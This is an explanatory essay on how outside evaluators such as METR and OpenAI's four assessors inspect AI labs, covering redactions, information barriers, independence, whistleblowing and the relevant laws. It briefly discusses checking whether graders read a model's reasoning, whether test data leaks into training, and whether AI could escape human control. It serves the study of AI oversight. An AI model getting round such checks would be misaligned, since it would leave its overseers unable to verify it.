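METR's first large report from inside Anthropic lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because Anthropic redacted it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR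 Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

For this report, Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. The work began in August, two months before the October announcement, so later reports may have stronger protection. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see roughly where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR's judgment of the redacted material.

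Even so, METR's access revealed something the public could not have found. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less certain. In it, Anthropic gave a best estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

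METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator afraid to contradict its host would probably have left this out.

It is less clear whether METR may inspect Anthropic's information barriers. With access like the risk team's, METR might be able to check whether the reward software can read a model's reasoning. But a risk team doesn't necessarily see door records, file-access logs or lists of who belongs to each compartment, so such access doesn't give METR a definite right to examine those records or to trace whether test questions have reached the training data.

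Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators check training set-ups for mistakes that reward or penalize a model's reasoning. They also want evaluators to test what internal agents can access, though as of September 2026 they knew of no embedded assessment that had done so. They treat the protection of model weights as a subject for later pilots.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models to test. In November 2026 it went further and announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, agreements with four embedded assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI; Transluce, which develops tools for examining models; and Goodfire, an interpretability company.

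Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. A delay gives the company time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it, but it also keeps customers and regulators from learning about the weakness while it still matters.

Assessors check only the barriers within their scope. An assessor whose scope is a model's behavior has no general right to see who opened the shared code repository or how OpenAI divides its projects. OpenAI has to agree to each scope, so it can keep a weak barrier out of all four scopes.

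METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which are direct competitors, so the Brewer-Nash rule would bar anyone who had read one company's files from reading the other's. METR could follow the rule by assigning separate staff to each company, but someone at METR would still have to compare the findings, and that person would be above the wall for both companies.

### What a government examiner can do

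Anthropic compares METR's staff with resident bank examiners. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, keeps examiners permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Like METR's staff, these examiners get to know one institution well by working there for a long time, but a bank has to admit them.

The same is true of the SEC's inspections of brokers. Section 17 of the Securities Exchange Act requires brokers to keep records and lets the SEC examine them. The SEC can also issue subpoenas when it investigates a suspected violation.

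| | SEC examiners at a broker | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Federal law | An agreement | Agreements |
| What they may see | The broker's records | Roughly what Anthropic's risk team sees | What the agreed scope covers |
| Power to compel records | Yes, through the SEC | No | No |
| Penalties for a weak barrier | The SEC can seek fines and court orders | None | None |
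| Publication | Findings about a firm usually stay confidential unless they lead to a case | METR publishes, after redactions | Assessors publish, after redactions and possible delays |

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the comparison with bank examiners is misleading because Anthropic can revoke all of METR's authority. Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees.

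Gyges is right about METR's legal power. But METR can publish its disagreements with Anthropic, while government examiners usually keep their findings about a firm confidential. If Anthropic ended the arrangement after an awkward report, customers and politicians would notice. That gives METR some influence, but only if Anthropic cares about the criticism, and the power to fine the company would give it much more.

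Payment can also affect independence. METR took no money from Anthropic for assessing the company's research, but it used Anthropic's models for free. Anthropic does pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, and says that pooled or government funding would be better. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

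### The dismissed researchers

Employees can also be a check on a company, but an information barrier can stop them from telling outsiders what they find. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three researchers. The company told CBS News that its investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the three worked on safety and had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

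This is OpenAI's side of an employment dispute, and outsiders can't judge it properly without knowing what the researchers shared. If they shared a valuable training method, OpenAI was enforcing an ordinary need-to-know rule. If they shared evidence of a danger that OpenAI did not intend to disclose, the same rule kept outsiders from learning about something that might affect them.

About six weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would give four outside organizations access to confidential information for safety purposes. This is consistent with the dismissals, because a company can reasonably insist on choosing who receives its secrets. But it leaves OpenAI's management to decide which outsiders may learn about the company's safety problems. The dismissals may also make employees more reluctant to talk to the assessors OpenAI has approved.

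Charnock and colleagues recommend that agreements with evaluators preserve whistleblowing rights and make exceptions to confidentiality for serious safety concerns. They also note that employees may tell an evaluator working in their office things they have not raised with management. An embedded evaluator could therefore give worried staff a way to reach an outsider, provided the company's confidentiality rules clearly allow it.

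### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, but the law does not require an independent audit. Every three months by default, developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

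SB 53 directly covers one kind of internal barrier. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering, including by insiders. The company can be fined up to $1 million for making a false statement about following its framework. The law doesn't require compartments for other secrets or a barrier between tests and training.

The law also protects employees responsible for safety who report certain serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. Private safety organizations are not on that list, so this protection would not cover a researcher who reported to one instead.

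New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows the Californian approach. It requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The department supervises banks and has long experience of examining companies from the inside, but the act mainly requires disclosure and doesn't give the office resident examiners at AI companies.

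Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law's safety-framework rules, according to Charnock and colleagues. If a company makes promises about internal barriers in its framework, the audit could cover them.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and protect those models against theft. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. The code calls for qualified independent evaluators, with some exceptions, and for protection against insiders who might steal a model's weights. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, have independent experts evaluate a model, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever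 is higher.

The Commission's powers come closest to a securities examiner's. But none of these laws has an equivalent of Section 15(g), which makes a poor information barrier a violation in itself. A regulator could probably act against weak protection for model weights. It would find it harder to act against a leaked test set or a badly run compartment, unless the failure also broke a duty to evaluate risks properly or made one of the company's public statements false.

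### More access or more secrecy

The companies object to outside inspectors mainly because each one is another person who could leak. METR's six staff add little to the risk from thousands of employees, but an evaluator with broad access, like a safety reviewer who sees every project, could reveal secrets from many compartments. Evaluators may also overhear conversations unrelated to their work.

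Attackers also target evaluators' own computers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March 2026 and used up a lot of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

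These attacks are partly a reason to embed evaluators, because inspectors who work on a company's own devices don't need to take its secrets elsewhere. Charnock and colleagues suggest logging what evaluators open, keeping them away from unrelated work, and making them wait before joining a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they have supervised. With strict enough rules, an evaluator might be less likely to carry secrets to a rival than an ordinary employee, who may be free to join one immediately.

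Too many restrictions could defeat the purpose, though. A company that controls evaluators' notes and approves each request for data can keep them away from its worst problems. Charnock and coauthors therefore want companies to grant requests by default and give reasons for any refusal. They recommend keeping evaluators there continuously, since a company can tidy up before a scheduled visit, and publishing a detailed report at least every three months. Evaluators who stay for years may grow too friendly with their hosts, so colleagues who work elsewhere should review their findings.

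Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that the debate about inspectors is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, and companies seldom make precise claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra argues that developing safety standards requires public evidence, because researchers can't build on private judgments they can't examine.

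Internal barriers are easier to audit in this respect. An inspector can test whether a grader can read a model's reasoning, or whether a former team member can still open a project's files. The inspector could publish how many barriers they tested and how many failed without revealing what the barriers protect. A company would have less commercial reason to redact the results, although it might want to fix the failures before publication.
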